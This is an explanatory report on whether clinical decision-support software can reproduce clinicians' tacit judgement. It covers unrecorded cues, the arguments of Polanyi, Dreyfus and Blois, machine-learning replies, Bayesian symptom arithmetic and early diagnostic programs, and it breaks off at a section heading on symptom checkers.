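# Clinical judgement beyond recorded symptoms, and whether decision-support systems can capture it

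## What clinicians notice and what the record keeps

Clinical judgement is how a doctor or nurse decides what is wrong with a patient, how serious it is and what to do next. It draws on facts that go into the medical record, such as age, reported symptoms, blood pressure and test results. It also draws on things that mostly go unrecorded, such as pallor, posture, a relative's worry or a sense that something is off. Hospitals and general practices now use software that estimates risks and suggests diagnoses from the record. The missing information may limit how much of a good clinician's judgement this software can reproduce.

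Chida (2026) describes an ordinary case in *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*. As a medical student in a Miami clinic, Chida took a patient's history of abdominal pain with constipation and settled on irritable bowel syndrome, a common gut disorder that is unpleasant but not dangerous. The supervising doctor asked the patient the same questions. Then he paused and looked at her face, and Chida noticed for the first time that she was looking at the ground. The doctor told her that they had known each other for a long time and that she seemed worried. After a silence, she said that her sister had just learned she had stage 4 colon cancer, and that she was afraid of having it too. They talked for fifteen minutes about the sister, future screening, and why irritable bowel syndrome was still the most likely explanation.

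The lowered gaze prompted a question that brought out a family history relevant to the patient's screening, and a fear that the student's version of the visit would have left unaddressed. It did not change the diagnosis, on which student and supervisor agreed, and a program working from "abdominal pain, constipation" might well have reached the same one. Chida concludes that AI "cannot decide what deserves attention before data exist". This is an opinion based on one remembered visit. It is a fair criticism of software that relies on a typed list of symptoms, but less clearly applies to software with a camera and a microphone in the room.

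### Terms

Tacit judgement is a clinician's assessment that rests on cues or experience the clinician cannot fully put into words. Clinical gestalt is the overall impression of a patient, usually formed within minutes and before any test results. A gut feeling is a more specific sense of alarm or reassurance that the clinician cannot fully explain. This two-sided definition draws heavily on *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues, 2009), a focus-group study of 28 Dutch general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). Alarm meant that the doctor felt something was wrong but had no objective argument for it. Reassurance meant that the doctor felt confident about the outlook and the treatment, sometimes without a diagnosis, and doctors often recognised this feeling only in retrospect.

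Structured data is information in fixed fields: age, coded symptoms, laboratory values, and vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Free text is whatever the clinician types as prose. A decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk score or recommendation for a particular patient.

In this report, X stands for the recorded inputs, meaning everything about the patient that a given system receives. U stands for the unrecorded information, meaning everything the clinician perceives or learns that the system does not. Which information belongs to each depends on the system, so a photograph of the patient is part of U for a score based on blood tests but part of X for a program that analyses photographs.

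### What there is to notice besides symptoms

Doctors distinguish symptoms, which the patient reports, from signs, which someone else can observe. Most of what clinicians notice beyond the listed symptoms resembles signs, and all of it can be sorted roughly into five kinds.

Appearance is the obvious cue. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 studies of what makes ward nurses uneasy and identified 37 signs and symptoms. Nurses described patients as "porcelain pale", grey or clammy, or as having a look in the eyes "like a gaze". They mentioned movement and voice just as often, describing patients who could not finish a sentence, could not find a comfortable position, or kept pulling at tubes.

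Noticing a change from the patient's usual state is different, because it depends on knowing how the patient usually is as well as on what the clinician can observe at the time. One GP in the review *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) described patients who turn "a magnolia colour", and added that you have to know the patient. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, likewise treat knowledge of the patient as the baseline from which nurses work. A GP in Stolper's groups said that patients come in and sing their usual song, and the doctor becomes alert when it changes.

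Clinicians also notice context, such as the patient's home, their relatives, and why they came today and not last week. The HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* counted unstable housing, money trouble and family support among the main predictors of whether a patient would keep taking their drugs. Patients and relatives bring their own judgements too. In *How patients in general practice voice and value their gut feelings*, an interview study with 47 Dutch and Belgian patients, a gut feeling was the main reason for contacting a doctor, and mothers of sick children were particularly convinced that something was wrong.

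Finally, clinicians notice how a patient tells the history. Respondents in *Psychiatrists’ experiences of suicide assessment* said that eye contact, way of speaking and avoidance of a question merged into one overall impression. If a patient says "no" when asked about suicidal plans, the entry on the form is the same whether the answer came at once or after a long look at the window.

Some of this intuition comes from closely reading measurements that are already in the record. Douw's list also contains fever, irregular heartbeat and falling blood oxygen, and several of the studies traced worry to changes in vital signs too small to set off an alarm.

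### From the patient to the model

Information drops out at every stage between the patient and the software, for different reasons.

Clinicians can only record what they notice, and in Chida's case one of the two people facing the patient missed the gaze. Attention is limited, and typing uses some of it. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family physicians around Toronto who had used ambient scribes, programs that turn the audio of a visit into a draft note. Two reported that they picked up more from patients' faces and bodies when they weren't looking at the screen, such as rapid breathing or a patient guarding a sore spot. Reports from two physicians are thin evidence, though the finding is not surprising.

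Much of what clinicians notice never gets written down. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds in Australia and checked the notes against the footage. Of 1,230 points that mattered directly to the patient's progress, the notes omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% depending on which junior doctor wrote the notes. These figures cover only what somebody said aloud, so they exclude signs that nobody mentioned, such as a patient's grey face.

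Scribe software does not close the gap between what clinicians notice and what the record keeps, because its only input is audio. In Huang's study, 14 of 17 physicians described losing unspoken information. When a patient says it hurts "over here", the doctor has to say aloud that this means the left knee. One physician discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a woman who had metastatic cancer. The cancer was behind the whole conversation, but the draft note omitted it because neither of them had needed to mention it.

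Clinicians also leave things out of the record on purpose. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, interviewed 19 GPs in Oxfordshire, one of whom would never write "I've got a gut feeling" in a referral letter. Others looked for test results and guideline criteria that a specialist would accept. The letter then includes this evidence but not the gut feeling that led the doctor to look for it. Something similar may explain a discrepancy in Douw's review. Nurses told interviewers about the look in a patient's eyes and about knowing something was wrong without being able to give a reason, but these categories were absent when researchers tallied the emergency calls nurses had made out of worry. The categories that remained were ones such as breathing and pain.

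Coding removes more detail from the record. *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss* (Price, Stapley and colleagues, 2016) used data from British practices, in most of which a GP had to pick a code to open an entry and could then type freely underneath. Price and colleagues looked for mentions of blood in the urine, jaundice and abdominal pain in the records of patients with bladder or pancreatic cancer and of matched controls. Of 20,958 mentions, 7,951 (38%) existed only as text. According to *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research*, GPs tend to put severity, uncertainty and complications in the text, under a single summary code. Emotional distress often goes uncoded too. In *Recording of patients’ mental health and quality of life-related outcomes*, most of the women who reported significant anxiety or depression had no code for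 it. Some of these women were taking medication for it, so their GPs evidently knew.

The loss is systematic, which matters more than its size. Among patients with blood in the urine, the symptom was recorded only in free text for 18% of those who turned out to have bladder cancer and 42% of those who did not. Price and colleagues infer that GPs code what they already think significant. Including the text records cut the estimated chance of bladder cancer given blood in the urine from 4.0% to 2.9%, and that of pancreatic cancer given jaundice from 12.8% to 6.3%. A code therefore carries some of the doctor's judgement, and a model trained on codes picks up a little of U, though nobody intended it to.

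Even less information reaches the model. The database that Price and colleagues used stopped collecting free text in 2013. *Incidence of 'Low-Risk but Not No-Risk' Features of Cancer* puts the resulting undercount at up to 30% of patients for vague symptoms such as abdominal pain. Researchers commonly assume that a patient with no code for a symptom did not have it, and *Weight loss as a predictor of cancer and serious disease* states this assumption openly. On hospital wards, the inputs can be fewer than ten numbers. An early warning score, which flags patients at risk of deterioration, typically adds up points for breathing rate, blood oxygen, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and alertness.

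American law encourages this last step. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, sets out which programs are not regulated as devices. One condition is that the program does not analyse medical images or sensor signals, and a picture taken for another purpose counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical one. The program may use "medical information", which FDA slides describe as the kind of information clinicians can generally tell each other in conversation. A developer who wants to avoid device regulation therefore has a reason to leave out images of the patient's face. *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles*, an article on when to put patients on a ventilator, argues that an experienced doctor makes enormously different assessments at the bedside and by telephone.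 If that is right, software in the unregulated class is always limited to the kind of information the doctor gets by telephone.

### Measuring whether a judgement is any good

Clinicians can notice a real cue that the record leaves out and still gain nothing useful from it. To find out whether a cue helps, researchers compare the clinician's judgement with the patient's eventual diagnosis. Suppose a GP sees 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have an undiscovered cancer, and feels alarm about 12 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980.

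- Sensitivity is the share of ill people correctly flagged: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of well people correctly cleared: 882 of 980, or 90%.
- The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of disease. Alarm occurs in 60% of the ill and 10% of the well, so the ratio is 6, and the odds go from 20:980 to 120:980.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random ill patient above a random well one: if it does so in 80 of every 100 such pairs, the AUC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score 1.

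The GP's alarm is a yes or a no, so many pairs tie. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.75.

Two other common figures are the positive predictive value and the odds ratio. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 12 of 110, or about 11%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 86% of flagged patients would be ill in a clinic where half the patients had cancer. The odds ratio divides the odds of disease in flagged patients by the odds in unflagged ones, which gives 13.5 for this GP. This looks much more impressive than the likelihood ratio of 6, but both describe the same performance.

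### Three claims that get run together

Someone who says that software cannot capture clinical judgement may mean that nobody can state the judgement as rules, that the information is missing from the recorded inputs, or that no instrument could record it. Instruments here include cameras, microphones, scales and blood analysers, but not a person filling in a form. Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false.

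A rule about weight loss is easy to state, and scales are cheap. But British GPs weigh most of their patients infrequently, so a doctor may see that a patient's clothes have become too big while the record holds no recent weight. In that case, a decision-support system can't apply the rule because the data is missing.

One of the Oxfordshire GPs had a patient with several mildly abnormal laboratory results. None would have triggered a referral alone, and the GP could have explained away each one, but together they gave the GP a gut feeling, and the patient did have cancer. Every result was a machine measurement in the record. If the GP could not have said how the results added up, the case supports only the claim that such judgement cannot be put into rules, and a program that learns from examples may not need a rule.

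No sensor measures how much something hurts, but software can still use a patient's own rating of pain. The patient gives a number out of ten, the nurse enters it, and some early warning systems apply a simple rule to it.

Each claim, if true, calls for a different response. The no-rules claim needs to be divided further. *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) borrows from philosophy a distinction between tacit knowledge that cannot be expressed and tacit knowledge that is merely left unsaid. Douw's 37 signs suggest that a fair amount of ward intuition is of the second kind. The missing-data claim needs a test of relevance. A system can at best estimate P(Y | X), the probability of the patient's outcome Y given the recorded inputs X, while a clinician may be able to draw on P(Y | X, U), where U is what the clinician notices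 beyond those inputs. If the two probabilities are equal, U does not help to predict the outcome. As for instruments, four of the five physicians who tried *PhenoPad*, a note-taking system with a microphone and camera, thought recordings would usefully complement their notes, since recordings can capture reflexes, disordered movement and facial expressions.

The patient in Miami is a mixed case. A camera could have recorded her gaze, and "ask a patient who won't look at you what is worrying her" is a good rule. But the supervisor also knew what she was like on other days, which a camera installed that morning would not have recorded.

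## Arguments that tacit judgement cannot be computed, and the replies

The no-rules claim owes most to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The reasoning behind that line is in an earlier paper. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, takes the case of riding a bicycle, which he can do without being able to tell how he keeps his balance. His Polanyi explanation goes roughly like this:

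1. People can tell what they know when they attend to it directly, or "focally".
2. To recognise a whole, people rely on its details while attending to what the details mean together. They know the details only "subsidiarily".
3. Nobody can know a detail in both ways at once, and anyone who stares at a single detail loses its bearing on the whole.
4. People therefore cannot fully tell which details they relied on, or how they put them together.

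Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* draws support from Gestalt psychology, which had shown that people see parts differently inside a whole than in isolation. The phrase "clinical gestalt" borrows the same word. Polanyi also gave a medical example, in which a student looking at chest X-rays for the first time sees ribs, a heart and some blotches, and cannot follow what the radiologist is talking about. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student starts to see the lungs and the signs of disease in them.

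Polanyi's argument shows at most that the expert cannot state the rule, though someone else might be able to. Polanyi himself gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which riders follow without knowing it. Applying his conclusion to computers also requires assuming that a program can only follow steps somebody has spelled out. With that assumption, the argument supports the no-rules claim. It does not support the other two, because clinicians can rely on a detail only if it reaches their eyes, ears or hands, and an instrument might detect it too.

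Clinicians who cite Polanyi often have a different problem in mind. Terracciano (2026), in *Why artificial intelligence in medicine cannot replace clinical intuition*, recalls a night as a senior paediatric resident. A teenage boy had come in with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. His laboratory results were improving, and he could give his name, the date and where he was, which a chart records as "alert and oriented". But his eyes were glazed, his speech was very slightly slurred, and he was too still. Two colleagues thought he was just tired, but Terracciano disagreed, citing how fast the boy's blood chemistry had changed and the risk of brain swelling. By morning the boy had brain swelling and was in intensive care with a breathing tube.

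Terracciano had no word for what was wrong at the time, but the essay uses the words glazed, slurred and still. These cues can therefore be stated, but they were missing from the chart, so the story is better evidence for the missing-data claim than for Polanyi's. A microphone might have picked up the slurred speech. The story is also a single case in which the alarm turned out to be right, and doctors are less likely to write essays about false alarms.

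### Experts who have stopped using rules

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, went beyond Polanyi's claim that experts cannot state the details of their skills. They argued that experts don't follow rules at all. In their account, beginners learn rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a set speed when learning to drive. After a great many cases, people come to see a new situation as like earlier ones and respond without working anything out. If an engineer asks experts for their rules, they fall back on the ones beginners use. They concluded that a program built from those rules can reach competence but not expertise.

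The Dreyfuses' argument was aimed at expert systems, programs made of rules that engineers had drawn from interviews with specialists. MYCIN, which advised on infections in the 1970s, is the usual example. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, acknowledged that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. That fits the Dreyfuses' prediction, but programs can also go unused for practical reasons, such as the time it takes to enter the data.

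The view that much of a physician's reasoning is tacit remains popular in medicine. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) cite Polanyi and the Dreyfuses for it in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, which reports a survey of 39 physicians. Their "tacit reasoning index" averages answers about how hard physicians find it to put their reasoning into words and how much they rely on intuition. They conclude that what physicians leave out of their notes is often what connects one visit to the next, such as an unresolved worry or a new interpretation of an old finding. The study is decent evidence of how physicians experience their own thinking, but it cannot show whether a program, rule-based or otherwise, would reach the same decisions.

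### Blois and the open start of a diagnosis

Marsden Blois, a physician who worked on medical computing, asked which parts of diagnosis computers could take over. *Clinical Judgment and Computers* (Blois, 1980) argues that doctors can perform any step of medical reasoning by judgement, but only some steps can also be computed. Blois thought the important question was "Where must we use human beings?"

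His answer used a picture of diagnosis as a funnel. Zeng-Treitler and Nelson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Translate Big Data Into Improved Medical Care*, explain it in a written debate between an optimist about AI (Zeng-Treitler) and a more cautious physician (Nelson), who had built an early diagnostic program with Blois. Put as premises, the argument is:

- When a patient first walks in, at point A, almost any fact might matter and almost any illness is possible.
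- The work at point A is deciding what is relevant, which is different from managing facts.
- Questions and tests then narrow the problem, until at point B there are only a few possibilities and a known set of facts.
- Computers do well when somebody has defined the problem, and badly at deciding what is relevant.

So computers belong near B, and people have to handle A. This supports the no-rules claim as it applies to relevance. It also supports a version of the missing-data claim, because a system has no recorded inputs X to work on until somebody has decided what to ask and write down.

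The last premise describes the software of the time, and Blois himself appealed to empirical evidence for where the line falls, so the line can move. Nelson still thought in 2019 that relevance had proved hard to compute. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have since made it considerably easier. They accept a description of anything in ordinary prose and can raise possibilities that no engineer listed in advance. But they start from a description whose writer has already moved some way from A towards B.

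### The reply from machine learning

A system that learns from examples does not need anybody to state a rule. Suppose a hospital has records of n past patients, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and known outcomes y₁ to yₙ. The program searches through a large family of functions f for one that makes the average error small:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

L measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. The chosen function may contain millions of numbers, and neither the doctors nor the programmers could put it into words. With enough data and a suitable L, f(x) approaches P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the recorded inputs.

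This removes the premise that Polanyi's argument needed and that held for the systems the Dreyfuses criticised. Both accounts of human experts could be correct without implying anything about machine learning. Polanyi's X-ray student even resembles a learning program, since the student looked at picture after picture while somebody said what was in them. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) criticise most medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, but they count several image-reading systems as successes, including ones that detect diabetic eye disease, classify skin cancers and find breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. The paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos concludes more generally, in *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding*, that a machine learning model can turn the pattern of a senior doctor's intuition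 into a risk score.

The Dreyfuses anticipated this reply in a 1988 essay on neural networks. They accepted that a network could learn without rules, but objected that it would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, a human body and a human sense of what matters. This objection may hold for comforting a frightened patient, but it seems much weaker for reading a photograph of a retina, so it has to be argued separately for each task.

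Other writers hold that the limits are permanent. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2023), in *AI in Medical Diagnosis*, deny that replacing decision-makers is just a matter of time, because decisions also draw on very human capacities such as creativity. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that the permanent obstacle is that systems learn from populations, while doctors treat individuals. A clinician interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that no algorithm processes, or ever will process, everything that goes into judgement: what patients say, what they leave unsaid, how they look when they say it, and a gut feeling shaped by 20 years of similar patients.

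The first of those two sentences is probably right about most hospital software, but the list gives no argument for the second. A system can take a patient's appearance as input and train on 20 years of similar patients. The gap between populations and individuals doesn't distinguish doctors from machines either, because doctors also apply knowledge gained from other people to each new patient.

### What learning still needs

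The reply works only under three conditions, and medicine often fails to meet them.

A program can use a cue only if the cue is in its data. Image-reading programs largely meet this condition because the picture contains most of what the specialist would look at. Sokol and colleagues warn that such self-contained tasks aren't typical of medicine. They describe two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, whose measurements are the same at one moment. A model given only those measurements must make the same prediction for both, though one patient is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. Adding earlier measurements easily fixes this problem, but a model can't use a patient's grey face as a cue if nobody photographed or described it.

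The outcome label a model learns from has to be trustworthy. Chess has a clear winner, which is one reason a program can learn it by playing against itself. Zeng-Treitler remarks that in medicine, death is sometimes the only definitive outcome. Sokol and colleagues give the example of sepsis in children, a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. The current criteria require signs of organ failure and a suspected or confirmed infection. In practice, an infection counts as "suspected" if a doctor ordered a test for microbes, and doctors order too many of these tests. A model trained on this label therefore learns partly what sepsis looks like and partly what makes doctors worry. It may pick up some of their good instincts as well as their mistakes.

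A model can outperform experts if it is trained on a better label than their opinions. In *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, health informatics researcher Charlotte Blease describes a model that predicted arthritis pain from knee X-rays. It was trained on the pain itself, not on radiologists' opinions of the joint. She reports that it accounted for 43% of the differences in pain across race, income and education, compared with 9% for radiologists. The X-rays contained useful information that the radiologists had missed. Clinicians know more than they can tell, but arguments from tacit knowledge tend to overlook the possibility that the data also contain information clinicians don't know.

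Finally, there have to be enough cases for a system to learn from. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and 1 in 200 of those who have it show some telling sign. A million records will contain 1,000 people with the disease and only five with the sign. Nelson makes the related point that, for a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin, having eaten lettuce for lunch can outweigh the information in a genetic test.

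Some facts that matter are so odd that no dataset will cover them, like the broken leg in the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a fact that should override a formula. In *Dr AI will see you now*, a review of Blease's book, the anaesthesiologist Ronald Dworkin describes seeing a surgeon kissing a nurse in a car park. Later that week he worked in theatre with the same surgeon and another nurse, whom he took to be the jilted girlfriend. A suture needle went missing at the end of the operation. The patient's breathing tube was clogging and had to come out soon, but the team first had to make sure the needle wasn't in the abdomen. Dworkin remembered how furiously the second nurse had torn open a suture pack, guessed that the pack had flown off, and found it in a basin of blood and saline, within about eight feet of where she had stood.

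Dworkin says that no AI could have done this. A model trained only on past operations would be useless here, because no hospital has a training set of cases involving jilted nurses and lost needles. But Dworkin had no such training set either. He combined one observation with general knowledge about angry people, which a language model also has in plenty. The model would have lacked information about the kiss and the sound of tearing, so the story is another example of missing data rather than of the difficulty of rare cases.

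### Judgement that produces the data

The argument from presence starts from the fact that data are sometimes missing because nobody did what was needed to obtain them. A clinician chooses where to look, presses on the abdomen, asks again in different words and watches the reaction. Each choice depends on the clinician's judgement so far, so the judgement partly produces the data. If so, a system that receives only the finished record relies on somebody having already judged well, and more careful record-keeping would not change that.

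One example is Chida's supervisor, who saw a lowered gaze and asked about worry. Dworkin gives a rougher one. A patient with a history of drug abuse denied using cocaine in the past 24 hours. Recent use can make anaesthesia dangerous, and Dworkin, suspecting a lie, told the patient that he would die if he was lying. The man went pale, his eyes widened, and he admitted taking the drug a few hours earlier, a reaction no sensor could have recorded before Dworkin provoked it.

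Nelson makes the same point about whole databases, calling medical data "theory laden", meaning that most observations exist because a clinician thought a particular disease was worth checking for. *Diagnostic reasoning as artificial intelligence emerges*, an article on the emergency medicine site First10EM, compares the early search to finding a spot on a map. Novices scan from left to right, while experts head for a landmark without quite realising it. On this view, a clinician can form a hypothesis only after the search has found a pattern, so a system that starts from codified information misses the first part of diagnosis.

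These arguments weigh heavily against a program that reads a finished chart. They apply less to a system that asks its own questions and orders its own tests, because it makes many of the choices itself. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which language models outperformed physicians at gathering information and at choosing tests with cost in mind. If these results hold up on hospital wards, they refute the idea that only a person can decide what to find out next.

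The studies it describes include simulated examinations, though. Their format resembles a teaching exercise that the physician Dhruv Khullar describes in *If AI can diagnose patients*. In the early 1900s Richard Cabot, a Boston doctor, held seminars in which an expert received a former patient's file and probed for more detail. A file can supply answers, but it doesn't show a patient looking at the floor while giving them, and it contains a finding only because some clinician once looked for it. Simulated cases therefore test the choice of the next question much better than they test the ability to notice what nobody asked about.

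Touch is another gap, because bots do not currently perform physical examinations, as the Melbourne GP Halloran (2025) points out in *Will AI replace doctors?*, a critical review of Blease's book. A nurse could examine the patient and report the findings, but then a person is again deciding what counts as tender.

A chatbot could also try to provoke a reaction. It can produce Dworkin's warning word for word, and with a camera it might detect the patient's eyes widening. It is unknown whether a program would frighten the patient as much, but he might also have had less reason to hide things from one. Blease cites research showing that patients tend to disclose more to machines, particularly about embarrassing symptoms, which suggests that a clinician's presence can suppress information as well as elicit it. She also recalls that in 1966 the first person to discuss their health with a computer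 liked it better than "the physicians upstairs". Dworkin knows of this research and offers the cocaine case as a counterexample, but the fact that one patient lied to a doctor and then confessed is weak evidence of what he would have typed into a tablet.

The argument from presence is thus a form of the missing-data claim, and its strength depends on what the system can do. It is about who directs the instruments, so it gives little support to the claim that no instrument could record the cues.

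### Blease and the critics

Blease has been the most prominent recent advocate of the view that doctors' judgement is overrated. She trained in philosophy and lectured in it before moving to health informatics, according to Uppsala University's *AI saves more lives than doctors* (2025). In her book *Dr Bot* (2025), she argues that AI could eventually do much of what doctors do now. She compares the two by asking "who or what makes fewer mistakes?" She acknowledges that AI makes errors and has biases, but argues that doctors also tire, disagree with one another, fall behind the research and let biases affect rushed decisions.

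That is a good question for anyone who praises intuition, but some of her evidence comes from the late stage of diagnosis. In one study she cites, researchers gave a chatbot 50 clinical cases, ten of them rare conditions, and it named 90% of the rare ones within eight suggestions. That is a small sample, and somebody had already assembled the cases. Her critics' stories mostly come from the early stage, where a doctor notices something in a room. Both sides could be right about their own examples. The knee X-rays and the research on disclosure are a bigger problem for her critics, because in those cases doctors missed information, or never received it, near the start of diagnosis.

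Dworkin also argues from principle that AI lacks judgement. He distinguishes abstraction, which goes from many cases to a general concept, from judgement, which goes from the concept back to the individual case, and says AI works only with abstractions, "that is, with words". He expects it to diagnose depression or fibromyalgia whenever the written criteria are met, without judging whether the diagnosis suits the patient. This is a fair description of a checklist but a poor one of a model trained on images or heart tracings, which may involve no words at all. As for language models, researchers can measure whether they overdiagnose.

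Doctors are split. Halloran objects that Blease blames doctors for failures of funding and insurance, and plays down the benefits of empathy. Lehman (2025), a retired GP, sides with Blease in *Book review*, arguing that the job exceeds human capacity however hard doctors try. Lantos reached a similar view as a patient. He had a dangerous heart rhythm, and his cardiologists offered several treatments without making clear which was right for him. ChatGPT gave him an optimistic and a pessimistic account of his prognosis on request, and he found it more helpful than the doctors for understanding his situation. He now half expects machines to do the explaining while doctors insert the stents. Kolata (2026), in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, reports that Jonathan Chen, a Stanford internist, rehearses hard conversations about dying patients with a chatbot and is uncomfortable with how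 good it is. These reports concern conversation, which many people assumed would be the last part of medicine that machines took over. They provide little evidence about whether software can spot a patient who is about to collapse.

### Who answers for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that doctors must own treatment decisions, even if they see no more than a machine does. In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and no "correct" answer settles that. Trials also leave out many of the patients doctors see. Good medicine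 therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone has to answer for the departure. In their view, this requires reasoning about the decision and having a stake in how it turns out, and an AI has no such stake.

These premises include none of the three claims about tacit judgement. Even if a system received everything the clinician perceives, so that U was empty, and predicted every outcome as well as anyone could, Parsons and Rodman would still want a clinician to be responsible for the choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Their argument concerns responsibility and values, so evidence about pallor or gut feelings can neither support nor undermine it. The American Medical Association takes a similar position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which discusses preserving the profession's core responsibilities as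 technology changes. As an association of physicians, it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

It isn't obvious that a doctor has to own the decision, since the patient lives with the result and a hospital or manufacturer can be held liable. Medical Economics also raises the prospect that AI could become accurate enough that doctors who overrule it do more harm than good on average. In that case, giving doctors the final say to preserve accountability would make patients' health worse on average.

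One of Parsons and Rodman's premises is the empirical claim that a clinician who will have to answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". This is probably true, but the difference doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Fear of blame can make a doctor more careful, but it can also make a doctor order a scan the patient doesn't need.

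## Tests of systems that reason from reported symptoms

Much of the evidence that software can diagnose patients comes from tests that give it their symptoms and findings as text. On the hardest written cases, the best systems now do far better than general physicians. How relevant these results are to signs such as pallor or a lowered gaze depends partly on how a diagnosis is calculated from symptoms.

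### How symptoms add up

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability with new evidence. It multiplies the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio of each finding in turn.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, so the odds are 1:99. One patient reports three symptoms, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.

- If the symptoms are independent, the odds become 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 to 99, or 8:99. The probability is 8/107, about 7.5%.
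- If all three symptoms reflect a single fact, that fact counts only once. The odds become 2:99 and the probability about 2%.
- If the symptoms are independent and the patient also looks ill, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 80:99 and the probability about 45%.

"Independent" means that among people with the disease, having one symptom doesn't make another more likely, and that the same holds among people without it. Real symptoms often break this condition. If a questionnaire asks about tiredness, low energy and needing to rest, someone who slept badly will tick all three. The exact rule allows for this by taking each new symptom's ratio only among patients who already have the earlier ones:

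LR(s₁, s₂, s₃) = LR(s₁) × LR(s₂ | s₁) × LR(s₃ | s₁, s₂)

When the later symptoms always accompany the earlier one, their ratios are 1 and they add no information. A program that still multiplies by 2 three times gives this patient a probability nearly four times the correct one. Such a program can also underestimate the probability, since two complaints that are harmless alone may be alarming together.

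Programmers often assumed independence anyway, because estimating how findings occur together takes too much data. Thirty yes-or-no findings have more than a billion possible combinations, far more than the number of patients any hospital has seen.

Likewise, the "looks ill" sign adds little if the patient looks ill only because of a fever that is already on the list.

Suppose the sign is independent, and that half the people with the disease look ill, compared with 5% of those without it. Of 1,000 patients who report the three independent symptoms, about 75 have the disease. About 84 of the 1,000 look ill, and 45% of those have the disease. Of the 916 or so who look well, only 4% have the disease. A program that receives only symptoms gives all 1,000 patients the same 7.5% probability. This is right on average, so the program's predictions would appear accurate when compared with the whole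 group's outcomes. A clinician who can see the patients would treat the two groups very differently.

### Early programs and the doctors who filled them in

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his group in Leeds used this arithmetic in a program to diagnose patients with sudden abdominal pain. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates the program, AAPhelp, to 1971. AAPhelp treated findings as independent and chose among a few common causes, such as appendicitis and a perforated ulcer. In 1972 the group reported a trial with 304 patients. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor on the team was right in 79.6%.

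This was an impressive result for such a crude assumption, but it does not show that a computer can replace a doctor's observation. A doctor had questioned and examined every patient and entered the findings on a form, which had boxes for the patient's mood and colour as well as the site of the pain. The computer only combined those findings, and X included pallor because a doctor had seen it and ticked a box.

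A group in Pittsburgh developed INTERNIST-1 in the 1970s to cover the whole of internal medicine. It scored how strongly each finding suggested each disease and how often the disease produced that finding. In 1982 its developers, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers, tested it on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. It did about as well as the doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease, and could not explain how it had reached its conclusions. Its inability to reason about the order of events is a serious weakness, because nurses and GPs often judge a patient by a change from the usual.

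Other Bayesian programs reached expert level in narrower fields, including kidney disease and trauma, but did not spread widely. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) attributes this largely to the labour of collecting probabilities that linked each finding to each disease.

### Symptom checkers

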